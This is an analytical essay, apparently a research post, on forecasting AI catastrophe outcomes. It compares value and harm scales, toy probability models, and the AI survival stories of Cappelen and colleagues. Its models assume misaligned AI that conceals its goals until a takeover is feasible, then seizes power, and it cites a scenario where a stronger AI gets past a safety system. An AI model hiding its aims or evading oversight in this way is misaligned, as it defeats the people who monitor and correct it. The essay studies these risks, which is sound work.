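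Some misaligned AIs might do valuable things by accident. In Yudkowsky's prediction market, one possible explanation for an okay outcome is that an AI's strange motivations happen to produce a universe full of cheerful, conscious life and spare existing people. Traders gave this a 3% chance of being the right explanation if things do turn out okay. That price is weak evidence about futures that achieve less than 20% of the possible value, or ones where the AI kills everyone before creating anything valuable.

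If AIs learn human values quite accurately, as Grace argues they may, *a* is more likely to be high. But a takeover is itself evidence that training went badly. The reader who disagreed with Greenblatt argued that developers who managed to make an AI properly care about people would probably have prevented the takeover too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an AI could share most human values and still seize power. In one of Grace's examples, an AI might misread people's inaction as a wish to keep the world as it is, and crush every attempt to improve it.

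The lower peak on the harm scale is therefore not very secure. A takeover could plausibly kill everyone, but it could also kill a large part of humanity or almost nobody, and the estimates depend on guesses about motives. The peak near zero on the value scale is considerably more secure, as long as value is proportional to resources, because it doesn't require anyone to die. It would largely disappear only if AIs often did things people would value with a world they had seized against people's will.

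## Whether keeping control would lead to a near-best future

The calculation of the value lost in a takeover assumed that people would use their own share of the universe as well as possible, but they might not. If humanity avoids a takeover and then builds a future worth 30% of the best achievable one, the outcome is in the middle of the value scale. A near-binary forecast therefore requires some reason to expect that most futures under human control would be close to the best achievable.

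*Beyond Existential Risk*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, makes the fullest case against such an upper peak. It calls the all-or-nothing picture Dichotomy and finds three arguments for it, each with serious problems. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarises the paper.

### Two clusters of futures

According to Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". Possible futures cluster at either low or near-zero value or at high value, with little probability in between.

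Dichotomy supports Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, only if two further assumptions hold. People must be able to change the probability of the bad cluster, and differences within a cluster must be tiny compared with the gap between clusters. The paper's formula adds an action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, to its trajectory impact, which comes from changing the value of a surviving world. Under these assumptions, the trajectory impact is always small.

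In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates how far a future in which humanity survives could fall short of the best feasible one. His example uses an 80% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century and an average value, if humanity does avoid it, of 10% of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would then gain 2% of the best future's value (0.2 × 0.1), while making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9). Raising the average from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

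But different distributions could produce an average of 10%. Every surviving future might be worth about 10%, or one in ten might be near-best and the rest almost worthless. The second case is nearly binary, with an overall 8% chance of a near-best future and a 92% chance of a nearly worthless one. A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* found a similar claim plausible, namely that most things that could permanently keep civilisation from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Those futures would count as existential catastrophes even if people were in charge of them. A weaker form of Dichotomy would then hold, but keeping control would no longer be what separates near-best futures from nearly worthless ones.

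### Whether surviving societies converge

Bostrom expected an upper peak because he thought many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a society good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers an immortal dictator whose regime never falls. Society would take whatever form the dictator preferred, from the worst possible to the best. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. If moral knowledge does change what people want, a dictator who likes their present aims has a reason to avoid it. The paper reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts still thought such a ruler would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future.

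One reason for optimism is that selfish wants are easier to satisfy than moral ones. Suppose that spending x on yourself gives you satisfaction of ln(x), and spending y on a moral cause gives you y/1,000. An extra unit is worth 1/x if you spend it on yourself and always 1/1,000 if you give it away, so you keep the first 1,000 units and give away the rest. With 2,000 units you give away half, and with a million you give away 99.9%. People with even a weak moral preference could therefore devote most of a very rich civilisation's resources to moral causes.

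Other preferences can be just as hard to satisfy. Some people might want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or to build endless temples to the wrong god. Present behaviour isn't encouraging either. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, while the roughly $16 trillion they own would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which cause a good deal of moral disagreement. But politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may do the same with AIs. Some of today's agreement could also disappear. Almost everyone values health and wealth because they are useful for almost any purpose, but people may disagree about what to use them for once they have plenty of both.

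Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people's moral views would converge, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the correct view might strike most people as bizarre, and they might not act on it. If there aren't, it is hard to see why people with different starting points would end up with the same values. Even two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which of an astronomical number of possible experiences was best.

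A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that people who want to do whatever is right, and aren't attached to a particular cause, are likely to build similar futures. They will be unsure what is right, but theorems about rational agreement suggest that their opinions will converge if they pool their evidence. However, the standard theorems assume that people start from the same prior beliefs, which is doubtful in ethics. The argument also doesn't depend on what is actually good, so people could converge on a mistaken view and build similarly mediocre futures.

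### Whether value has a low ceiling

An upper peak could also exist because near-best futures are easy to reach. They would be easy to reach if value had an upper limit and most surviving civilisations came close to it.

A ceiling on value can make the future nearly all-or-nothing, which a wide range of possible sizes can't do alone. In *How binary is longterm value*, an online discussion, one participant argued that future value spans so many orders of magnitude, up to perhaps 10⁵⁰ happy lives per century, that hardly any plausible forecast would put much probability in the middle. Another replied that a forecast could cover that range without being binary.

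Both are partly right, as a toy forecast shows. Suppose the total wellbeing in the future, W, is equally likely to fall in each of 20 powers of ten. Value is proportional to W if there is no ceiling, and equal to tanh(W/c) if there is one. The tanh curve rises almost linearly at first and then levels off, reaching 76% of its maximum when W equals c.

| How value depends on wellbeing | Lowest tenth of the value scale | Middle share | Highest tenth |
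|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, no ceiling | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Levels off at a hundredth of the largest total | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| Levels off at a ten-billionth of the largest total | 45% | 6% | 49% |

In every row, intermediate outcomes have very little probability, but near-best outcomes have a large share of it only when the ceiling on value is low. The ceiling must still be well above the value of the present world, or there would be little to gain from a long future.

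MacAskill and Assadi test the idea of a low ceiling with a common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Intuitively, they say, no future is good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

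That intuition implies only that common-sense utopia has more than 0.1% of the value of the best future. To conclude that it has more than 90% of that value, we would have to refuse the gamble even if the chance of the better future were 90%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe how such a world could have a grave flaw its inhabitants didn't notice. It might be far too small, or treat digital minds as property when they deserved better. It might pursue happiness when knowledge and friendship mattered more, or the reverse. In their toy model, value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand are worth at least 0.48. If 0.48 marks the top of the scale, the distribution has a single peak at the bottom, with about 81% of futures in the lowest tenth of the scale,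 0.2% in the highest tenth and 19% in between.

Theories with a ceiling on value also face a difficulty if the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole. If the universe contains many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total value only slightly. A curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the value humanity adds would again be roughly proportional to the resources it uses. To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to humanity's own contribution.

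Suffering is a further problem because a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse, even though a paradise ten times larger may not seem ten times better. If badness has no limit, the value of futures can range far below zero instead of clustering there. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If one utopian system were enough to come close to the upper limit on goodness, a universe full of hells would be so much worse than utopia was good that even a one in 10²² chance of it could make humanity's survival bad on average. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that vast numbers of beings would live such lives if they could end them, except where someone created suffering as a threat.

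Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes a newer theory on which an experience adds less value when many similar ones already exist. Total value has a limit because the possible variety of experiences is limited. The theory avoids some paradoxes, but it doesn't make a near-best future easy to reach. Each experience covers a tiny part of the possible variety, so a civilisation of people much like us would presumably remain far below the limit.

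### Whether only the best use of resources counts

The third argument rests on a premise that MacAskill and Assadi call Extremity of the Best. It holds, roughly, that the best uses of resources produce on average over a thousand times as much value as the other worthwhile things people are likely to do with them. The argument doesn't require convergence or a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. On this view, a civilisation would achieve nearly everything by filling the universe with valorium, and almost nothing by comparison if it did anything else, including building common-sense utopias everywhere.

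The comparison has to be with what future people are likely to do with matter, not with everything that could be done with it. Even if most possible uses are worthless, people may still be likely to choose valuable ones, just as General Motors makes working cars although almost every arrangement of metal and plastic fails to be one.

There is some evidence that the best experiences are extreme. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

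The paper also describes a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten neutral years. If the best possible experience were several thousand times better than anything you have known, the three days would be worth more. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten good years are better, or at least that the answer is unclear. But people may be bad at imagining such experiences, and human brains didn't evolve to reach the greatest possible joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right given how little evidence there is.

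Extremity of the Best would rule out middling futures for any civilisation that makes a single choice about all its resources. It doesn't make a near-best future likely, because whoever makes that choice, such as the immortal dictator, would still have to know what valorium is and want it.

### Dividing the universe

Civilisation may never make a single choice about how to use its resources. Different groups could settle different parts of space, and if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the initial division could last indefinitely. A future in which 40% of resources go to valorium and 60% to things of little value is about 40% as good as the best one. Individuals might also divide their own resources between moral and selfish purposes. Dividing resources in these ways could therefore lead to futures of intermediate value even if Extremity of the Best were true.

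A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected that division among a vast number of groups would have the opposite effect. If 1,000 equal groups each had an independent 30% chance of choosing valorium, the future's value would nearly always be between 27% and 33%, because the differences between groups would average out. With a separate chance of extinction, the distribution would have two narrow peaks, one at zero and one at 30%.

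This is a good objection to the claim that division disproves Dichotomy, because Dichotomy doesn't require the upper cluster to be near the best achievable value. But it wouldn't help someone who expects a near-best future, since almost every surviving future would fall well short of that. The groups' choices also may not be independent. If a shared culture made valorium popular or unpopular everywhere, the total could again be almost anything.

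### Averaging over theories

Nobody knows which of these theories about value is right. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty tends to put some probability on middling futures, because averaging a two-peaked distribution with one that isn't usually gives something in between. For example, suppose that on one theory the future is equally likely to be worthless or perfect, and on another it is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The middle share is zero on the first theory and 80% on the second, so someone who finds them equally plausible gets an average of 40%.

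The paper then qualifies this argument, because the stakes may be far higher on one theory than on the other. Suppose that, in some common unit, the perfect future is worth 1,000 on the first theory and 10 on the second. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, every future on the second theory falls in the lowest hundredth. The average now has 75% of its probability in that hundredth, 25% at the top and none in the middle, so Dichotomy holds again.

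Whether one moral theory dominates depends on how we compare units of value across theories. If we treat the best future as equally valuable on every theory, no theory can dominate. If we instead assume that every theory assigns the same value to some ordinary event, such as stubbing a toe, then a theory on which the best futures are vastly better has vastly higher stakes. Philosophers disagree about which method is right and whether such comparisons make sense at all.

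MacAskill and Assadi's main reply is that letting high-stakes theories dominate leads to absurdity. Suppose we give a 10% chance to a theory on which the best future is worth 1,000, a 1% chance to one on which it is worth 100,000, and a 0.1% chance to one on which it is worth 10 million. Their contributions to the average are 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If the pattern continues, each less likely theory contributes more than the last, and the average is not finite. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence plausibly makes the expected value of humanity's future undefined. These problems are a reason to distrust the method of comparison, but they don't show that the high-stakes theories are false.

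Averaging across theories is also a limited guide to what will actually happen. It can hide two peaks that really exist, just as averaging confident forecasts can create two peaks that no forecaster predicted. The average, which places more probability between the peaks, is a reasonable guide for someone who has to decide under uncertainty, but one of the theories in it may still be correct, and that theory may have two peaks.

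### What would restore the upper peak

The simplest way to restore the upper peak is to assume an aligned superintelligence that reliably works out what is good and then pursues it. Such an AI could reach a near-best future even if very few possible futures qualify, just as engineers can build aircraft even though very few arrangements of metal can fly. In the model with five factors, an AI that raised each factor to 98% would achieve about 90% of the maximum.

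This assumption requires much more than alignment as developers usually mean it. There has to be an answer for the AI to find, and the AI has to do more than what its users want, since an AI that did only that would also serve the dictator. If value is proportional to resources, the AI or people who follow its advice must also control at least 90% of the resources before anyone makes a bad decision permanent.

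It is unclear whether a near-best future would count as keeping control. According to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, some people think a great future must have recognisably human values, and would find it empty if AI successors made the decisions. Others think a great future must differ radically from humanity today, perhaps even in who lives in it. Both camps want to avoid an obvious AI catastrophe, but they disagree profoundly about what should come next.

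Trade could produce a near-best future with less agreement. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought considers partial agreement followed by trade the most likely route to a mostly great future if the target is narrow. Trade works badly when both sides want all the resources for different purposes. Threats could also ruin it, for example if one group threatened to mistreat animals to extort resources from people who care about them. After weighing these arguments, MacAskill puts the average value of a surviving future at 5% to 10% of the best, compared with under 1% in his earlier work.

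*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* reaches a middling forecast with a shorter argument, based mainly on the expectation that many parties will continue to compromise. It gives coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have AI pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, as an example of a moral goal that is probably too ambitious for humanity to pursue. The essay recommends AI advisers that don't flatter their users, and better treatment of AIs to show that people are willing to cooperate and trade. The forecast is rough and personal, and the essay doesn't try to prove it. The compromise it describes is plausible, although Forethought's galaxies example shows that a compromise can sometimes give everyone nearly all they want.

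The good end of the harm scale is much easier to reach, because it requires only the absence of harm. Common-sense utopia would qualify, even if it were far less valuable than the best possible future. So would a world where AI hurt nobody and life went on much as it does today.

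## Comparing the premises by weakening one at a time

Some premises do much more than others to keep probability out of the middle. A small model with invented numbers can show which ones. It needs six probabilities:

- m, the chance that powerful AI is misaligned
- h, the chance that a misaligned AI hides this until a takeover is feasible
- d, the chance that the AI systems, alone or together, can then win
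- r, the chance that people can't recover from a lesser failure either
- t, the chance that an unrecoverable loss of control means total loss
- g, the chance that aligned AI leads to a near-best future

Misaligned AI takes over with probability hd. Otherwise there is a lesser failure, such as a botched attempt or a slow loss of human influence, and people fail to recover from it with probability r. In both cases, a permanent loss of control becomes total loss with probability t. Given misalignment, the chance of total loss is therefore

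T = t[hd + (1 − hd)r].

Every outcome that is neither total loss nor a near-best future counts as the middle. Its probability is

M = m(1 − T) + (1 − m)(1 − g).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that m is 0.3, r is 0.2 and the other four are 0.9. Then T is about 76%, and the forecast is 23% total loss, 14% middle and 63% near-best. The table lowers one premise at a time, then repeats this with m at 0.9.

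| Change | Middle (m = 0.3) | Total loss (m = 0.3) | Middle (m = 0.9) | Total loss (m = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 23% | 22% | 69% |
| h or d lowered to 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 57% | 34% |
| t lowered to 0.3 | 29% | 8% | 68% | 23% |
| g lowered to 0.3 | 56% | 23% | 28% | 69% |
| r lowered to 0 | 15% | 22% | 25% | 66% |

Which premise matters most depends on how likely misalignment is. When m is 0.3, most futures contain aligned AI, so the probability of an intermediate outcome depends mainly on what people do with it. When m is 0.9, only one future in ten contains aligned AI, so g hardly matters. With the other numbers unchanged, g and t matter equally when m is about 0.54. Below that, doubts about a near-best future add the most probability to intermediate outcomes, and above it, doubts about total loss do.

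Lowering h has the same effect as lowering d because only their product enters the formula. Lowering t has a slightly larger effect than lowering either, since t applies to every permanent loss of control, however it came about.

The small effect of r comes from the starting values. With those values, lesser failures make up only 19% of the cases with misaligned AI, so it rarely matters whether people recover from them. If h is 0.3, they make up 73%. Raising r from 0.2 to 1 then brings the middle back down from 26% to 10% when m is 0.3, and from 57% to 10% when m is 0.9.

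When r is 1, T equals t regardless of h and d. Someone who thinks even a slow or clumsy loss of control would be permanent can therefore doubt both hidden deception and decisive advantages and still expect a nearly all-or-nothing outcome.

On the harm scale, g drops out because a safe but mediocre future does no harm. The middle is at most m(1 − T), which is 7% or 21% with the starting values. It is probably less, since many lesser failures would kill far fewer than a tenth of all people. But t now means the chance that losing control kills nearly everyone, and that premise is doubtful because whether an AI would spare people is disputed. With t at 0.3, the upper limits rise to 22% and 67%. The weakest premise is therefore likely to be t on the harm scale and g on the value scale.

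### Where competition enters

Winner-take-all competition has no letter of its own because it acts by changing the other variables. Companies in a race cut corners on safety, which raises m. If one company gets far ahead and its AI is misaligned, nobody else has an AI strong enough to stop it, which raises d. If people stay in control, a single winner makes one choice for everyone and has no need to trade, which could raise or lower g.

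More misalignment makes middle outcomes less likely only if T is greater than g. Suppose racing raises m from 0.3 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The chance of total loss rises from 23% to 38%, and the chance of a middle outcome rises slightly, from 14% to 17%. But if g is 0.3, the same change lowers the chance of a middle outcome from 56% to 47%, because it replaces futures that were usually mediocre with futures that are usually lost.

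### Premises that rise and fall together

The table holds five numbers fixed while it changes the sixth, but evidence about one premise often bears on others too.

The premise that a failure can't be retried largely follows from decisive advantage, so the model treats every successful takeover as unrecoverable and applies r only to lesser failures. Adding a separate probability that a takeover is irreversible would mostly count the same doubt twice.

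Whether the AI hides also depends on its chance of winning, because waiting helps it only if it could win later. Suppose h and d are both 0.5. If they are independent, the AI hides and then wins 25% of the time. If it hides in exactly the cases where it could later win, that rises to 50%. With m at 0.9, the middle then falls from 59% to 42%, even though h and d are unchanged.

Very fast progress would strengthen several premises at once, because it would leave less time for alignment and for mistakes to come to light, and would widen the strongest system's lead. In a simple example, progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. The values of m, h and d are all 0.9 if it is fast and 0.3 if it is slow, and the other numbers keep their starting values.

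| Method | Total loss | Middle | Near-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average m, h and d first, then calculate | 26% | 38% | 36% |
| Calculate each world, then average | 38% | 26% | 36% |

The second method is right. The first uses the correct average for each premise but puts 12 percentage points in the middle that belong at the bottom. A forecaster who considers the premises separately and doubts each one can easily make this mistake.

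*A model based approach to AI existential risk* gives the formula behind the difference. The average of a product xy is the average of x times the average of y, plus their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. In the example, h and d both average 0.6, but their product averages 0.45 instead of 0.36. The essay includes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises. The essay treats these estimates as independent but warns that they probably are not.

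Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that people may find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so underestimate how correlated the premises are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each added premise lowers the final estimate. Carlsmith first put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised that to more than 10%.

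In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares multiplied the probabilities of just three premises (85%, 95% and 95%) to get 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because of the same bias and partly because catastrophe could happen even if not all three premises were true. Still, neither bias explains most of the gap between 5% and 77%, which Soares attributed mainly to disagreement about AI itself.

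### Ways of escaping catastrophe

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive AI for the next few thousand years. They find four main possibilities, which they call survival stories.

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
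- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some of these AIs do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Survival here means avoiding extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. Humanity still survives in this sense if AIs govern the world but leave people free in their personal lives. Cappelen and colleagues describe the futures in which humanity survives without ranking them, but the descriptions give some idea of how they would rank.

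A technical plateau would be safe on the harm scale because it is defined to exclude AI that could help terrorists destroy humanity. But it could easily be mediocre on the value scale if the best futures need abilities that such a world never gets. A permanent ban has the same drawback.

How the ban comes about also matters. People might agree to it after reflection, or AIs might persuade them, but Cappelen and colleagues put more hope in accidents. To lead to a ban, an accident would have to be large, clearly caused by AI, and hard to blame on a feature that developers could easily fix. They suggest that survivors would surely ban AI if it had killed half of humanity, which would be a middle outcome on the harm scale. Much smaller accidents, near the low end of that scale, are more likely and might sometimes be enough.

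This puts preventing accidents in conflict with preventing extinction. In one of their scenarios, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody sees a reason to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. They want people to be ready to use an accident to secure a ban, but they don't recommend causing accidents or letting them happen. Even then, the ban would have to last for thousands of years, and they know of no accident that has restrained a technology for nearly that long.

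The alignment story covers the widest range of outcomes. It requires only that AIs have no reason to destroy people, so it includes AIs that care only about obscure mathematics or leave for space. It also includes AIs that seize the Earth and keep people in "a kind of wildlife refuge", although Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not fully count as survival. In other versions, people escape to Mars or keep fleeing through space as the AIs' territory grows. Few people would die in the gentler versions, but humanity would lose most of what it could have had. In the six-letter model, many of these futures count as cases of misaligned AI with a low t.

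Oversight is less likely to lead to a lasting compromise, because it has to keep working. Any safety method depends on people, switches or software that can fail, and small risks add up. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that safe systems would encourage developers to build more powerful ones. As with repeated critical tries, humanity could still survive if the annual risk fell fast enough, but they expect safer and more dangerous periods to alternate until the accumulated risk proves fatal.

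Another possibility leads much more directly to intermediate outcomes. Dung points out in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that many superhuman AIs might hold one another in check, even if most were misaligned. Nobody would need to detect and disable them, because none could win alone. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth survival story and give a simple model of it.

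Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 40% chance of being aligned. If there is just one, humanity has a 40% chance of keeping everything and a 60% chance of losing everything. If there are many and their chances are independent, about 40% will be aligned. If the AIs then bargain and divide resources in proportion to their numbers, the aligned ones will get about 40% for humanity. Humanity's expected share is the same in both cases, but with many AIs its actual share will almost certainly be close to 40%.

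This result is fragile. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining, or the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity despite the others. Making an AI safe might also make it weaker, which would shrink humanity's share. If one flaw in training affected all the AIs, they would be aligned or misaligned together, and the outcome would be all-or-nothing again.

### From survival stories to a probability

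Cappelen and colleagues treat their four original stories as layers of protection. They estimate the chance that the first layer fails, then the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on, and multiply the four probabilities. They compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

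The paper also gives other sets of inputs. An "alignment fan" assigns 10% to technical plateau, 20% to cultural plateau, 50% to alignment and 40% to oversight. A "cultural plateau fan" assigns 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, in the same order. The paper reports the last column of the table below, and the other columns are calculated from the same inputs.

| Inputs | Survival by plateau | By alignment | By oversight | Destruction |
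|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for each layer | 99% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 50% for each layer | 75% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 28% | 36% | 14.4% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 33.5% | 13.3% | 5.3% | 47.9% |
| 10% for each layer | 19% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 65.6% |

Disagreements grow quickly when people multiply. The optimist in the first row is nine times as confident in each layer as the pessimist in the last, and the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. Someone who gives each layer between 5% and 25% gets a range of about 32% to 81%. (The paper puts the lower end at 24%, but 0.75⁴ is about 32%.)

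Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to get below 5%. The argument works if it is reasonable to leave a 20% chance that neither plateau happens, but someone much more confident of a plateau would not have to accept its conclusion.

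The other columns matter more for the shape of the distribution. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding, four-fifths of the surviving futures never get extremely powerful AI. Most of these futures could be safe but far from the best achievable, so a low probability of doom reached this way doesn't support an upper peak on the value scale.

### Missing dependence and missing stories

Like the six-letter model, these products have a problem with dependence between their factors. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, observes that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if people can align it. Suppose that half the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, oversight has a 25% chance of working instead of 50%, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a ban is a third, equally likely route to oversight,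 the chance of destruction rises to 10.4%, because the ban has already failed too.

Grossi gets the even splits from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one. Grossi concedes that the principle is controversial. The direction of the correction is more convincing than its size.

A failed attempt at one kind of safety could also make another kind less likely. In Grossi's example, an accident leads governments to ban AI research, but a system still becomes powerful by improving itself. Researchers then have only outdated methods for controlling it. An early ban could therefore reduce the chance of total loss if it held, but increase that chance if it failed.

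Vredenburgh, in a commentary on the paper, doubts that a technical plateau would be safe, because weak AIs could still cause the gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. Vredenburgh compares this to how banks ran down their cash reserves for years before the financial crisis. Banks that ran short could borrow from others, so no early failure prompted stricter rules. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years would count as extremely powerful by their definition. This keeps the definition consistent but makes a technical plateau less likely than it first appears.

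Vredenburgh also thinks the definition of survival should exclude futures in which people live on with very low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such futures are unlikely, because an AI that took enough resources to reduce people to subsistence would have the same reason to take the rest. This argument supports a high t for an AI that doesn't care about people at all, but an AI with a weak preference for keeping them alive might stop at subsistence.

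Conflict between AIs and people need not end in destruction. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that it would, pointing out that states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that peace between states relies partly on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power. The disagreement therefore depends on d, since a misaligned AI is much more likely to compromise with people who can still hurt it.

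Dung argues that the survival-story method gives an upper bound on the probability of doom, because it may leave out survival stories, and that arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, because they may leave out routes to catastrophe. Dung therefore recommends using both. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much.

Unknown stories are hard to allow for because nobody knows how many there are. Grossi shows that adding a single "other" layer with a 50% chance of working halves the 6.25% to about 3.1%. If "other" contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the figure drops to 0.39%.

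The six-letter model omits the possibility that nobody ever builds powerful AI. If the chance of that were 50%, and such a world fell in the middle of the value scale, the probability of a middle outcome would rise from 14% to 57%. The model also puts every disappointing future under human control in the middle, although some would be nearly worthless. With m and g both at 0.3, treating half of those futures as worthless would reduce that probability from 56% to 32%.

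It also leaves out gradual disempowerment by well-behaved AIs. And it sorts whole futures into aligned and misaligned. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports a similar complaint about Carlsmith's premises, namely that even if alignment is hard and one dangerous AI is misaligned, careful developers may already have aligned others and put them to work on defence. The value of d would be very different depending on whether they had.

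More detail would not settle the input values. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that researchers dispute both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the numbers to put into them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers estimated existential risk from AI, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

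Doubt about a model also affects how low the probability of the middle can be. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The paper addresses very low estimates of disaster, such as those for the Large Hadron Collider, but the same point applies to a low probability for the middle. Suppose an argument gives the middle a 1% probability, and there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If the middle would have a 50% probability in that case, its overall probability is about 6%, mostly because of the possible flaw.
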